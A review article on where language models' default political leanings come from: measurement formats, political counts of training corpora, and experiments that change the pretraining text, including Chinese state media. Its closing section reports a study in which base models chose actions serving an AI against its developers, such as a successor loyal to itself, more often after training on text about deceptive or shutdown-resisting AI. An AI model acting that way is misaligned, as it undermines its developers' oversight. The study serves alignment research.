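# Tracing Language Models' Default Leanings to Pretraining Data, Annotators and Developers

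## Defaults and the stages of training that could produce them

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on top of them. People use these assistants to look things up, draft and summarize, and many of their requests touch on questions where citizens disagree. Most of these requests do not ask for a view, but the answers often express one, and studies since 2022 have mostly found that it is left of center on standard political questionnaires. Researchers have attributed this to the text the models learned from, the people who rated their answers during training, and the decisions of the companies that built them, but they have not settled the question.

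Suppose a council member's aide asks an assistant for a one-page briefing on rent control, with no other instructions. The assistant has to choose which fact to put first. *Effectiveness of Rent Controls* (2026), a study of a Spanish policy, provides at least two candidates. Rents grew about 3 percentage points more slowly in the municipalities with controls than in the comparison group, against average growth of 7.2% a year before the policy. However, the quarter-by-quarter estimates show the growth rate falling in only one quarter. Opening with the first finding makes the briefing read as a case for controls, and opening with the second makes it read as a case against, even if every statement in it is true. The assistant also has to decide whether to include the complaints of the landlord and of the person still looking for a flat, and whether to end with a recommendation.

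Each of these is a gap-filling choice, meaning one that the instruction leaves open and the model has to make to answer. A default leaning is the position or value a model tends to express when neither the user nor the operator (the business that runs the assistant inside its own product) has asked for one. One briefing that opens on the single quarter is not enough to show a leaning, but nine hundred out of a thousand would be. Always giving both sides equal room is also a default, and someone who thinks one side is plainly right will not regard it as neutral.

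### From raw text to assistant

Developers begin with a corpus, the body of text from which the model will learn. Their engineers combine crawls of the public web with books and code, remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and set how much of each source and language to include. These choices can change the mix of arguments about a topic such as rent control even if nobody on the team has an opinion about it. For example, a filter that favors textbook-like prose may keep an economics lecture and drop a thread from a tenants' forum. The people who wrote the pages have the least say in this process, since they were writing for other readers. Sources also differ in the views they contain. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Reddit, whose users are far from representative of the wider population.

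Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model works through the corpus predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the correct token more likely. Engineers decide the model's size and the length of the run, but no one marks answers as good or bad at this stage. The result is a base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining and is a poor assistant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the standard illustration: a base model asked "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Given the headline of a landlords' newsletter, it will probably continue in the manner of one. This makes a base model's default leaning harder to pin down than an assistant's.

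Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. Staff, contractors or, these days, another model write the examples, and the company chooses the prompts and the house style. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions on subjects the examples didn't cover. Much of what the assistant says still comes from pretraining. But if the example briefings all end with a cautious paragraph on trade-offs, the rent-control briefing probably will too.

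Developers next collect preference data. They have the model produce several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine in the procedure that Timoneda describes. Annotators, people whom the company or its contractor pays to write or rank answers for post-training, then rank these answers from best to worst. The company's ranking instructions contain many judgment calls, and annotators use their own judgment on whatever the instructions don't cover. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers as the annotators would have. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, its forerunner of ChatGPT.

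Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a common algorithm for it is PPO. Another method, DPO, takes less computation because it skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Both are forms of preference optimization. Some companies also have a model do part of the ranking, guided by a model specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Researchers decide how strongly to optimize for the scores, and past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse in the annotators' own judgment. Annotators also tend to rank agreeable answers highly, so the assistant learns to agree with its user. This habit, called sycophancy, makes the assistant's default leanings considerably harder to measure.

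The last layer involves no training. Product and policy staff write a system prompt, which is an instruction the model receives before the user's first message, and it may well tell the model to offer no opinion on contested policy. They may also add a classifier that blocks some requests before they reach the model, or a filter that alters some of its answers. Staff can change any of this overnight. Timoneda notes that because developers disclose only part of the process, an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

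### Three ways to measure a leaning

A forced-choice test requires the model to pick one of the listed answers. The best known is the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. It offers two grades of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. The test's defenders know that this format is crude. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it because the experiment involves millions of responses, which would be impractical with free text.

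Other researchers let the model write and then have a second model score the result, usually for stance, meaning whether an answer supports, opposes or is neutral on a stated position. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests ("write a blog about ...") from real conversations with chatbots. It tested eight models on a large sample of the combinations and counted a default stance wherever at least half of a model's answers on a neutrally worded issue fell into the same one of six classes: five grades from wholly favorable to wholly critical, and refusal. Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212, though on 69 of those the stance was neutral. The scoring model's errors were mostly between answers that argued only for one side and answers that argued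 mostly for it, and it almost never mistook support for opposition.

A third approach infers a model's leaning from how it performs a task. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had 26 models label the political slant of about 1,000 news articles. The models' labels matched the reference for 19.2% of the "Far Left" articles and 2.0% of the "Far Right" ones. Such a result is closer to what users encounter, but it is harder to interpret as a leaning because a model may simply be bad at the task.

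### The answer depends on the instrument

A forced-choice test doesn't allow a balanced answer, which may be the most likely one for the rent-control briefing. Most studies add a line telling the model that it must choose. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) tested ten models without that line. Even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements, and the replies counted as invalid included positions too varied for any longer list of options to cover.

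In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values matters more, such as truthfulness or privacy, and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models chose one of these neutral options in 48% to 100% of cases. A forced ranking of values therefore rests partly on choices that a model would not make if it could answer neutrally. A ranking that excluded the neutral replies agreed better than the forced ranking with what the same models chose in concrete dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 means an identical order. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral replies, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, partly because few decisive choices were left to rank.

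Nobody has shown that forcing a choice always exaggerates a leaning. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, forced answers were close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural leanings were stronger without fixed options, and a third found the two formats fairly consistent. Format can also change which model appears most biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score of the models tested with closed answers (+16.4%) and the lowest with open ones (+1.4%). Much of that drop came from refusals, so the underlying bias may not be smaller.

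The wording of a question also affects the answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the term reversed the side the answer took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. The open models' answers reversed more often in multiple choice (24.0%) than in free text (9.8%). The free-text reversal rate depended on which model scored the answers, though human raters broadly agreed with the combined scores.

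The gap between models' answers on general principles and on specific cases may be wider still. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with parties of the left, as earlier work would predict. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 federal referenda and had them answer yes or no. One refused nearly all of them. The other eight, on the whole, agreed most with center and center-right parties, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its answers on the referenda. Forced choice cannot explain the difference, because both tests used it. Caution may be part of the explanation. xAI's Grok answered yes on 3 of the 48 referenda, whichever side had proposed the change. Language also affected some models more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same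 answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of the votes, and Mistral's model did so on 50%.

A model's leanings also depend on the task in which a question is asked. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of countries (which has the better vibes, which is more democratic) while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. For the Llama model they tested most closely, changing the task significantly changed the ranking in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the output. Answers to the bare question favored rich northern countries more than answers in the average task did, so a test without context does not measure a model's average behavior in use.

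Models' default answers also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on American survey questions, changing only a sentence in which the asker introduced himself. With no introduction, the answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker was "a conservative Republican", but rose only to between 85% and 93% when he was "a progressive Democrat". When the models were prompted to describe the person asking without an introduction, 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. In a further test, the models identified the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual left-leaning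 score partly reflects deference to an imagined auditor.

That conclusion should be discounted somewhat. The lopsidedness is partly due to the starting point, since a share that starts at 75% has little room to rise. Introducing the asker as a Republican may also work as a request for Republican answers, which the researchers partly acknowledge. And when they described the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers moved less than a tenth as much as they did for the Republican. Since the lean persisted even for the retiree, it is not only an accommodation to professors.

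Questionnaires also handle refusals badly, usually by leaving them out of the score. Timoneda counted them in 7,500 scripted conversations he ran with six assistants. In each conversation, the scripted user revealed their politics through small talk, then asked a political question and pressed for an answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, and Google's Gemma declined to take a position with any of them. Anthropic's Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost no one else. All six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The assistants can evidently take sides, and their refusals on abortion come from training or product rules.

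Models' scores on political questionnaires are still repeatable under fixed conditions. Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models three such questionnaires ten times each, and differences between models accounted for at least 90% of the variation in nearly every score. It is less clear what the scores measure. The "social" axis of the Political Compass Test is meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but it had almost no correlation (0.05) with another questionnaire's authority axis and a fairly strong one (−0.64) with that questionnaire's scale of cultural progressivism. A claim about a model's default leaning should therefore name the format, the language, the task and who appears to be asking. Otherwise, two studies that disagree about where a leaning comes from may be measuring different things.

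### What tracing would require

Similarity between finished models is weak evidence about its cause, as two of the studies above show. Barmettler finds that Chinese and Western models get similar results on his questionnaire and takes this as a sign against pretraining text as the cause; his leading candidate is preference optimization. Trhlik and colleagues find sensitivity to context in models from three countries and take this as a sign that it comes from pretraining. The two effects are different, so both explanations could be right. But the same kind of inference leads to different stages of training because neither study could alter a stage and measure the result.

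Strictly, tracing a leaning means changing one ingredient, such as the pretraining text or the set of annotators, while holding everything else fixed, and measuring the result with the same instrument before and after. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that doing this for their own results would require comparing successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) or comparing a base model with its assistant version. Outsiders can seldom do this with commercial models because the companies keep most of the ingredients and intermediate copies private.

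Some studies come close to isolating the source of a leaning. Researchers can pretrain the same small model on different text, or fine-tune one base model on different examples and with different methods. Fine-tuning several base models on each of several sets of examples also shows whether a leaning follows the base model or the examples. Comparing a base model with its assistant version, as researchers have done for the partisan representations inside Meta's Llama 3.1, shows the combined effect of post-training but cannot by itself separate the effect of the example answers from that of the rankings. Annotator studies can vary who ranks the answers or what instructions they get. Counts of political content in a corpus and audits of finished products change nothing in the training, so they can suggest a source for a leaning but cannot confirm it.

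## Political content counted in training corpora

Counting the political content of a corpus is the easiest way to look for the source of a leaning because it requires no model training. Researchers classify a random sample of documents by their politics. They then ask a model trained on the corpus about the same issues and measure how closely its answers match the balance of views in the documents. If most documents on rent control favor it and the model does too, the corpus is a plausible source. The method works only where a developer has published the training data.

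Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, applied it to three families of open models whose corpora do not overlap. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3 on Dolma 3, a very large collection of mostly web pages, and on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered one. Falcon 2's developers used RefinedWeb, a web corpus, and Pythia's used the Pile. The researchers also had the SFT examples and the ranked pairs for DPO used in post-training, but only for OLMo 3.

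The researchers sampled about 200,000 documents from most of the corpora, since classifying each 100,000 took roughly a day. When they doubled an early sample of 100,000 Dolma documents, the left-leaning share rose only from 4.1% to 4.3%. Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, labeled each document left, right or neutral. If only one label was neutral, the researchers used the other, and if one was left and the other right, they used Gemma's. "Neutral" covers both text without politics and text that takes no clear side.

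A third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, classified documents by whether they supported or opposed eight policies: an expanded welfare state, environmental protection, a "liberal society" (civil rights and minority protections), an open foreign policy, free-market economics, budget restraint, law and order, and limits on migration. The stance score for each issue is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the Pile, 2,697 documents supported a liberal society and 887 opposed it, for a score of about 0.5. For migration limits, 459 documents were in support and 533 were opposed, for a score of −0.07. The researchers scored the models' answers to 239 policy statements on the same eight issues in the same way.

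### What the corpora contain

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six collections. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pretraining corpora, 4.47 in the DPO pairs and 6.29 in the SFT examples. On average, the classifiers marked only 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents as left or right. Some of the political text in the post-training sets may reflect how an assistant is expected to behave more than its politics. One of the main topics among the political documents in both sets has "stereotypes", "inclusive", "diversity" and "harmful" among its top words, which suggests replies to offensive requests.

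The ratio leaves out political writing that takes no side. Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 of the neutral documents into topics. The largest clusters were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic, but 658 documents, about 2%, fell into a cluster on government and elections. That is a fair amount compared with the 5.4%, and a model can learn a balanced way of writing about politics from these documents.

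The ratio also doesn't show that the left-leaning and right-leaning documents are different kinds of text. For the corpora behind OLMo 2, the previous generation, the researchers traced documents to the websites they came from. In that version of Dolma, highly ranked news outlets among the 25 most common sources supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones. In the more heavily filtered Dolmino, the figures were 14% and 1%. The left-leaning text came largely from the Guardian and HuffPost. The right-leaning text in Dolmino came almost entirely from blogs, and its other sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. Quality filtering can therefore remove most of the conservative journalism while keeping the number of conservative documents roughly in proportion. A model trained on the filtered text might well write better arguments for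 rent control than against it.

The stance score on each issue had the same direction in all four corpora, despite their different levels of filtering, and the significant differences were only in its size. The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the four, differed from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 most consistently on foreign policy and free-market economics. A count of the finished corpus cannot show what the filters removed. For example, the filter for C4, an older web corpus, dropped every page containing a word from a banned list, which removed a disproportionate amount of text about LGBTQ+ identities.

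*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had language models adopt different personas to label C4 documents on 15 topics. It found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, in agreement with Ceron and colleagues. On economic topics, however, it found C4 fairly balanced, whereas in the pretraining corpora Ceron and colleagues studied, documents opposing free-market policy outnumbered supporting ones by between two and just over three to one. The corpora, topics and labeling methods all differ, so each finding could be right for the corpora it covers. But the general claim that web text leans left is much safer for social questions than for economic ones such as rent control.

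### The classifiers' errors

Ceron and colleagues tested their two classifiers, Qwen and Gemma, on 2,923 articles from American news outlets that human annotators had labeled. Qwen correctly identified 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, and Gemma's results were similar. About 86% of the articles that each model classified as left-leaning were correctly classified. Because the classifiers missed a larger share of left-leaning text than right-leaning text, the researchers suggest that the real share of left-leaning documents may be higher than they measured.

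Mistakes on neutral text could matter more, because nearly all of a corpus is neutral. Qwen assigned a side to about 10% of the neutral news articles, nearly twice the 5.4% of pretraining documents that the classifiers counted as political. The rule for combining the two models cannot correct these errors. Chat logs and computer code should cause far fewer mistakes than news does, but a test on news articles cannot measure how many fewer.

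These mistakes would distort the ratio only if they fell mostly on one side, and for the current classifiers they do not. Based on the published error rates, Qwen wrongly labeled about 93 test articles left and 105 right, and Gemma about 90 and 63. An earlier version of the study used Llama 3.1, whose errors were more lopsided. It labeled 14.1% of neutral articles left and 5.5% right, a ratio of about 2.6 to one, close to the ratio it then found in the pretraining corpora. The skew in the corpora is more credible now that two classifiers without this fault have also found it.

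The instructions to the classifiers are a weak point. They list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax", the tax's legal name, as a left-leaning one, so a plain guide to inheritance law might count as left-leaning. The stance judgments are also rough. On average, 78% of GPT-5.4-mini's labels were correct (precision), and it found 84% of the cases it should have (recall). The test had 200 documents per issue, of which only 8 to 28 opposed the policy.

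Since the classifiers are themselves language models, they may also bring their own leanings. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated with language models an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements were positive or negative. The models used the name of the party behind a statement to judge it. The human coders had been biased only about extreme parties, while the models were also biased about center-left and center-right ones. Sakhawat and colleagues' 26 models rarely matched the reference label for far-right news articles, which raises a similar concern. If a classifier reads ambiguous documents in line with its own default leaning, the corpus will seem to share the leaning of language models in general, and the correlation between corpus and model will be partly an effect of the measurement.

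Ceron and colleagues tried to check their ratio without a classifier. They matched web addresses to 94 news outlets whose slant humans had labeled, and 80% to 86% of the matched documents in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb came from left-leaning outlets. This check is weaker than it seems because it covered only documents that the classifiers had already marked as left or right, and because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning.

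### What the correlations can show

The models' political leanings mostly matched those of their training corpora. The models' output favored the welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics, budget restraint and limits on migration. Across seven pairs of model and corpus, the correlation between the model's eight scores and the corpus's averaged 0.88.

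| Model | Training data | Correlation | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 final version | DPO pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

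Five of the seven pairs come from OLMo 3, and the four pairs that involve a pretraining corpus have an average correlation of 0.84. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy issue, so the intervals are wide. Ceron and colleagues call most of them tight, but one of those runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers, a common problem when base models are given questionnaires. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) notes that even the order of "agree" and "disagree" in a question may change an answer. Such random noise would normally lower a correlation, so Pythia's true correlation may be higher than 0.66.

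A larger problem is that supporting the policy is the left-leaning position on four of the eight issues and the right-leaning position on the other four. A corpus that leans left will tend to score high on the first four and low on the rest, and so will a model that leans left for any reason. A green party's manifesto would probably also correlate well with OLMo 3, even though the model did not learn its politics from it. The high correlation therefore shows little more than that the model and the corpus both lean left.

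The evidence would be stronger if a corpus had an unusual profile and the model trained on it had the same one. The data offer a little evidence of this kind. Law and order has the weakest score in most of the corpora and most of the models. Pythia was the only model that slightly supported limits on migration, and the Pile differed significantly from Dolmino 3 on that issue. But Pythia also gave the least reliable answers, and a result on one issue could easily be due to chance.

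The corpora are mostly too similar to tell apart. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, even though the researchers chose model families with separate training data, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If one set of scores correlates with a second at *a*, and the second with a third at *b*, then the correlation between the first and third must be within √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of *ab*. Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, so its correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91, although its developers did not train it on the Pile. A high correlation therefore cannot identify which corpus influenced the model. At most, it points to the influence of what the corpora share, which is a great deal of English text from the web.

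In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used a finer set of questions, 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case they retrieved documents from five corpora by keyword (206 from Dolma for a case on lethal injection) and had Meta's Llama 3 70B score how far each document supported the ruling. They also asked eight assistants for their views on each case 30 times. Two versions of an early OLMo model correlated with Dolma, their own pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. But the same difficulty arose, because six of the eight assistants correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not match any of the corpora tested as its own training data. The researchers suggest this may be due to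 the non-English text in that data.

A shared left lean does not easily explain one result from Xu and colleagues. They compared the assistants with Americans who had answered the same 32 questions in a survey. If the assistants and the corpora only shared a left lean, the assistants should also have matched the Democratic respondents, but only Llama 3 70B of the eight clearly did. GPT-4o and both OLMo versions matched the corpora significantly better than they matched the survey groups. The assistants seem to share something with web text beyond a partisan lean. The comparison is imperfect because a language model scored the documents, while people answered the survey. The scorer was Llama 3 70B, which was also one of the eight assistants, so its correlation of 0.53 with a corpus partly compares the model with itself.

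The two studies reached different results on post-training data. Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlation there, 0.96 between the SFT examples and the model after SFT. Xu and colleagues found no significant link, perhaps because post-training data contain little about Supreme Court cases. The 0.96 correlation does not show that the SFT examples shaped the model's stances, because the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way. Its correlation with its last pretraining corpus was 0.91, and the intervals for the two correlations overlap. OLMo 3 is also the only family in the study whose training stages can all be inspected, so the comparison across stages relies on a single model family.

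Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal" and say the correlations do not establish that changing the data would shift a model's stances proportionally. The same limit applies to counts of narrower material, such as a count of Chinese state media in an open corpus.

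## Experiments that change the pretraining text

The correlations between corpora and models may come from a third factor that gave both the same lean. Researchers can rule this out by training the same model on two different bodies of text and comparing the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference. Researchers don't have to judge whether each of 200,000 documents leans left, but they still have to score the answers fairly.

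The main obstacle to these experiments is the amount of computing that pretraining takes. One of the experiments below used models of 6.9 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model, and each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Researchers therefore either pretrain a small model from scratch or pretrain a finished base model a little further on extra text. Further pretraining takes much less computing, but the new text comes last and all together, whereas in a real corpus the same documents would be scattered among billions of others. Text that comes late in training probably changes the weights more than the same text would have earlier, so further pretraining may overstate its effect.

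Using small models also limits what these experiments can show. Small models can't handle long or complicated tasks, so the tests are mostly short questions, often with two possible answers, and the post-training is simpler than what companies use. Such an experiment can establish that a kind of text moves answers in a certain direction, but it is a poor guide to how far the same text moves the answers of GPT or Claude.

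### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They started with GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, and RoBERTa, a model from the same period that fills in missing words instead of writing text. They pretrained both further on six collections of similar size, containing news articles and Reddit posts from the left, right and center. They first used a classifier to remove posts that might be hateful, because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

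Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction on the Political Compass Test. The largest shift that Feng and colleagues single out came after RoBERTa was trained on left-leaning Reddit posts. Its social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 after Reddit posts and 0.64 after news, and its economic score changed by 0.61 and 0.90, respectively. Training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not bring it near either end of the scale. Feng and colleagues take the small shifts as a sign that a model's leaning from its original pretraining is hard to change.

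RoBERTa answered only by filling the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probability of words like "agree" and "endorse" with that of words like "disagree". Training on a quarrelsome forum might make "disagree" more likely whatever the statement, so some of the shift could reflect tone more than politics. But the leanings also showed up outside the questionnaire. Hate-speech detectors built on the left-trained versions of RoBERTa scored one to two points higher on posts about Black people than those built on the right-trained versions. Neither model is much like a current assistant, but later researchers have kept the design, which trains copies of one model on different sets of text and gives every copy the same test.

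### Chinese state media, from the corpus to the chatbot

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) tries to connect such an experiment to commercial products. It reports six linked studies of text that the Chinese government wrote or selected. One study changes the text a model learns from, and the other five try to show that its result matters outside the laboratory.

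They first counted how many documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX shared text with what they call state-coordinated media. CulturaX is an open dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. They used two collections of state-coordinated media, one of about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and one of about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged 86% and 95% of them to involve copying.

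About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the corpus, which is roughly 12 times the share that matched the text of Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, while pages about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a question about Xi Jinping, because the answer is likely to draw mostly on pages about him.

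Companies keep their corpora private, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese pages and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models reproduced the rest almost exactly for 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other web pages. Models memorize only a small part of their training text, so even these rates are good evidence that the phrases were in it. They are weaker evidence about whole articles, because many of the phrases are slogans that also appear on many other pages, such as one that lists Xi Jinping Thought, the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences".

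The third study is the experiment. It used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights that anyone can download, which had very little Chinese in its pretraining text. The researchers pretrained copies of it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- news that the state controlled but had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
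- ordinary CulturaX pages, without those that resembled state-coordinated media.

They saved a checkpoint of each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. They then asked the models, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama 2 that had received only the English fine-tuning, and chose the one more favorable to China. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the further-trained model's answer about 50% of the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o chose that model's answer almost 80% of the time.

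All three sets of text made the model friendlier to the Chinese government, so some of the effect comes from Chinese web text in general. Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics from the same years, which suggests that how the scripts are written matters, not just what they cover. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the comparison model and the model trained on extra web pages said yes, the model trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, and the model trained on scripted news said that China is a democracy. The scripted news also affected answers in other languages, including English. Among these, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

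This step establishes causation only for this model and this way of training it. The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and the Chinese text was the last thing the model saw before fine-tuning. The 80% is also a measure of how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, a newer model, and in another variant translated the English instructions into Chinese. They say they do not know how closely any of this resembles commercial training.

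### From the experiment to commercial models

If Chinese state media influence commercial models in the same way, these models should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated answers so that each pair was in one language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favorable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, about chance, for other questions.

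With language models as judges, the figure for China rose from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap therefore does not seem to shrink as models grow, which is some reassurance about experiments on small models. The fifth study found a gap in the same direction using 952 questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

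These audits change the language of the question but not the model's training, so they can show that language affects the answer but not why. Chinese text may be more favorable to China than English text is, even without official influence. Developers may do less post-training in Chinese. A model may also infer who is asking from the language, and that alone can shift its answers, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with American partisans. The gap between languages is much smaller than some gaps between developers. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favorable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts about China. Its training text, its post-training or Chinese regulation could explain the difference, and the comparison cannot separate them.

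The sixth study covered 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so local media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's politics in its own language and in English, with about 134 questions per country. The less press freedom a country had in the Reporters Without Borders index, the more often the answer in its own language was more favorable than the English one. For the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favorable, or the local-language answer was slightly less favorable.

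The pattern mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, so it is not simply that some languages make models friendlier about everything. But it is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent writing exists online in their languages. Competing newspapers may also print more bad news about their own governments. Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to remove the state-coordinated text from a commercial model's corpus and retrain the model.

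The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues report that the memorization test and the Chinese-English and 37-country comparisons gave the same results with the newest models available at publication, and their project site presents these replications. The pretraining experiment has not been updated beyond Llama 3.1.

### Text about AI in models pretrained from scratch

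Further pretraining on a finished model can't show what the same text would do if it were present from the beginning, or whether full post-training would erase its effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied both questions with models they pretrained on about 550 billion tokens each. They tested how a model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. The web contains a great deal of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model may learn from it that AIs act this way.

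They compared four versions of the corpus. The first was ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and of hostile machines, about 9% of the documents, and repeated other documents to fill the space. They added synthetic documents to each of the other two, making up about 1% of the total, which language models had written as news stories, research papers, film plots and so on. In one version the AI systems in these documents behaved badly, and in the other they considered behaving badly and decided against it.

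The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered only situations from the article scenarios, so the textbook scenarios test whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, which served the AI against its developers' wishes.

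| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

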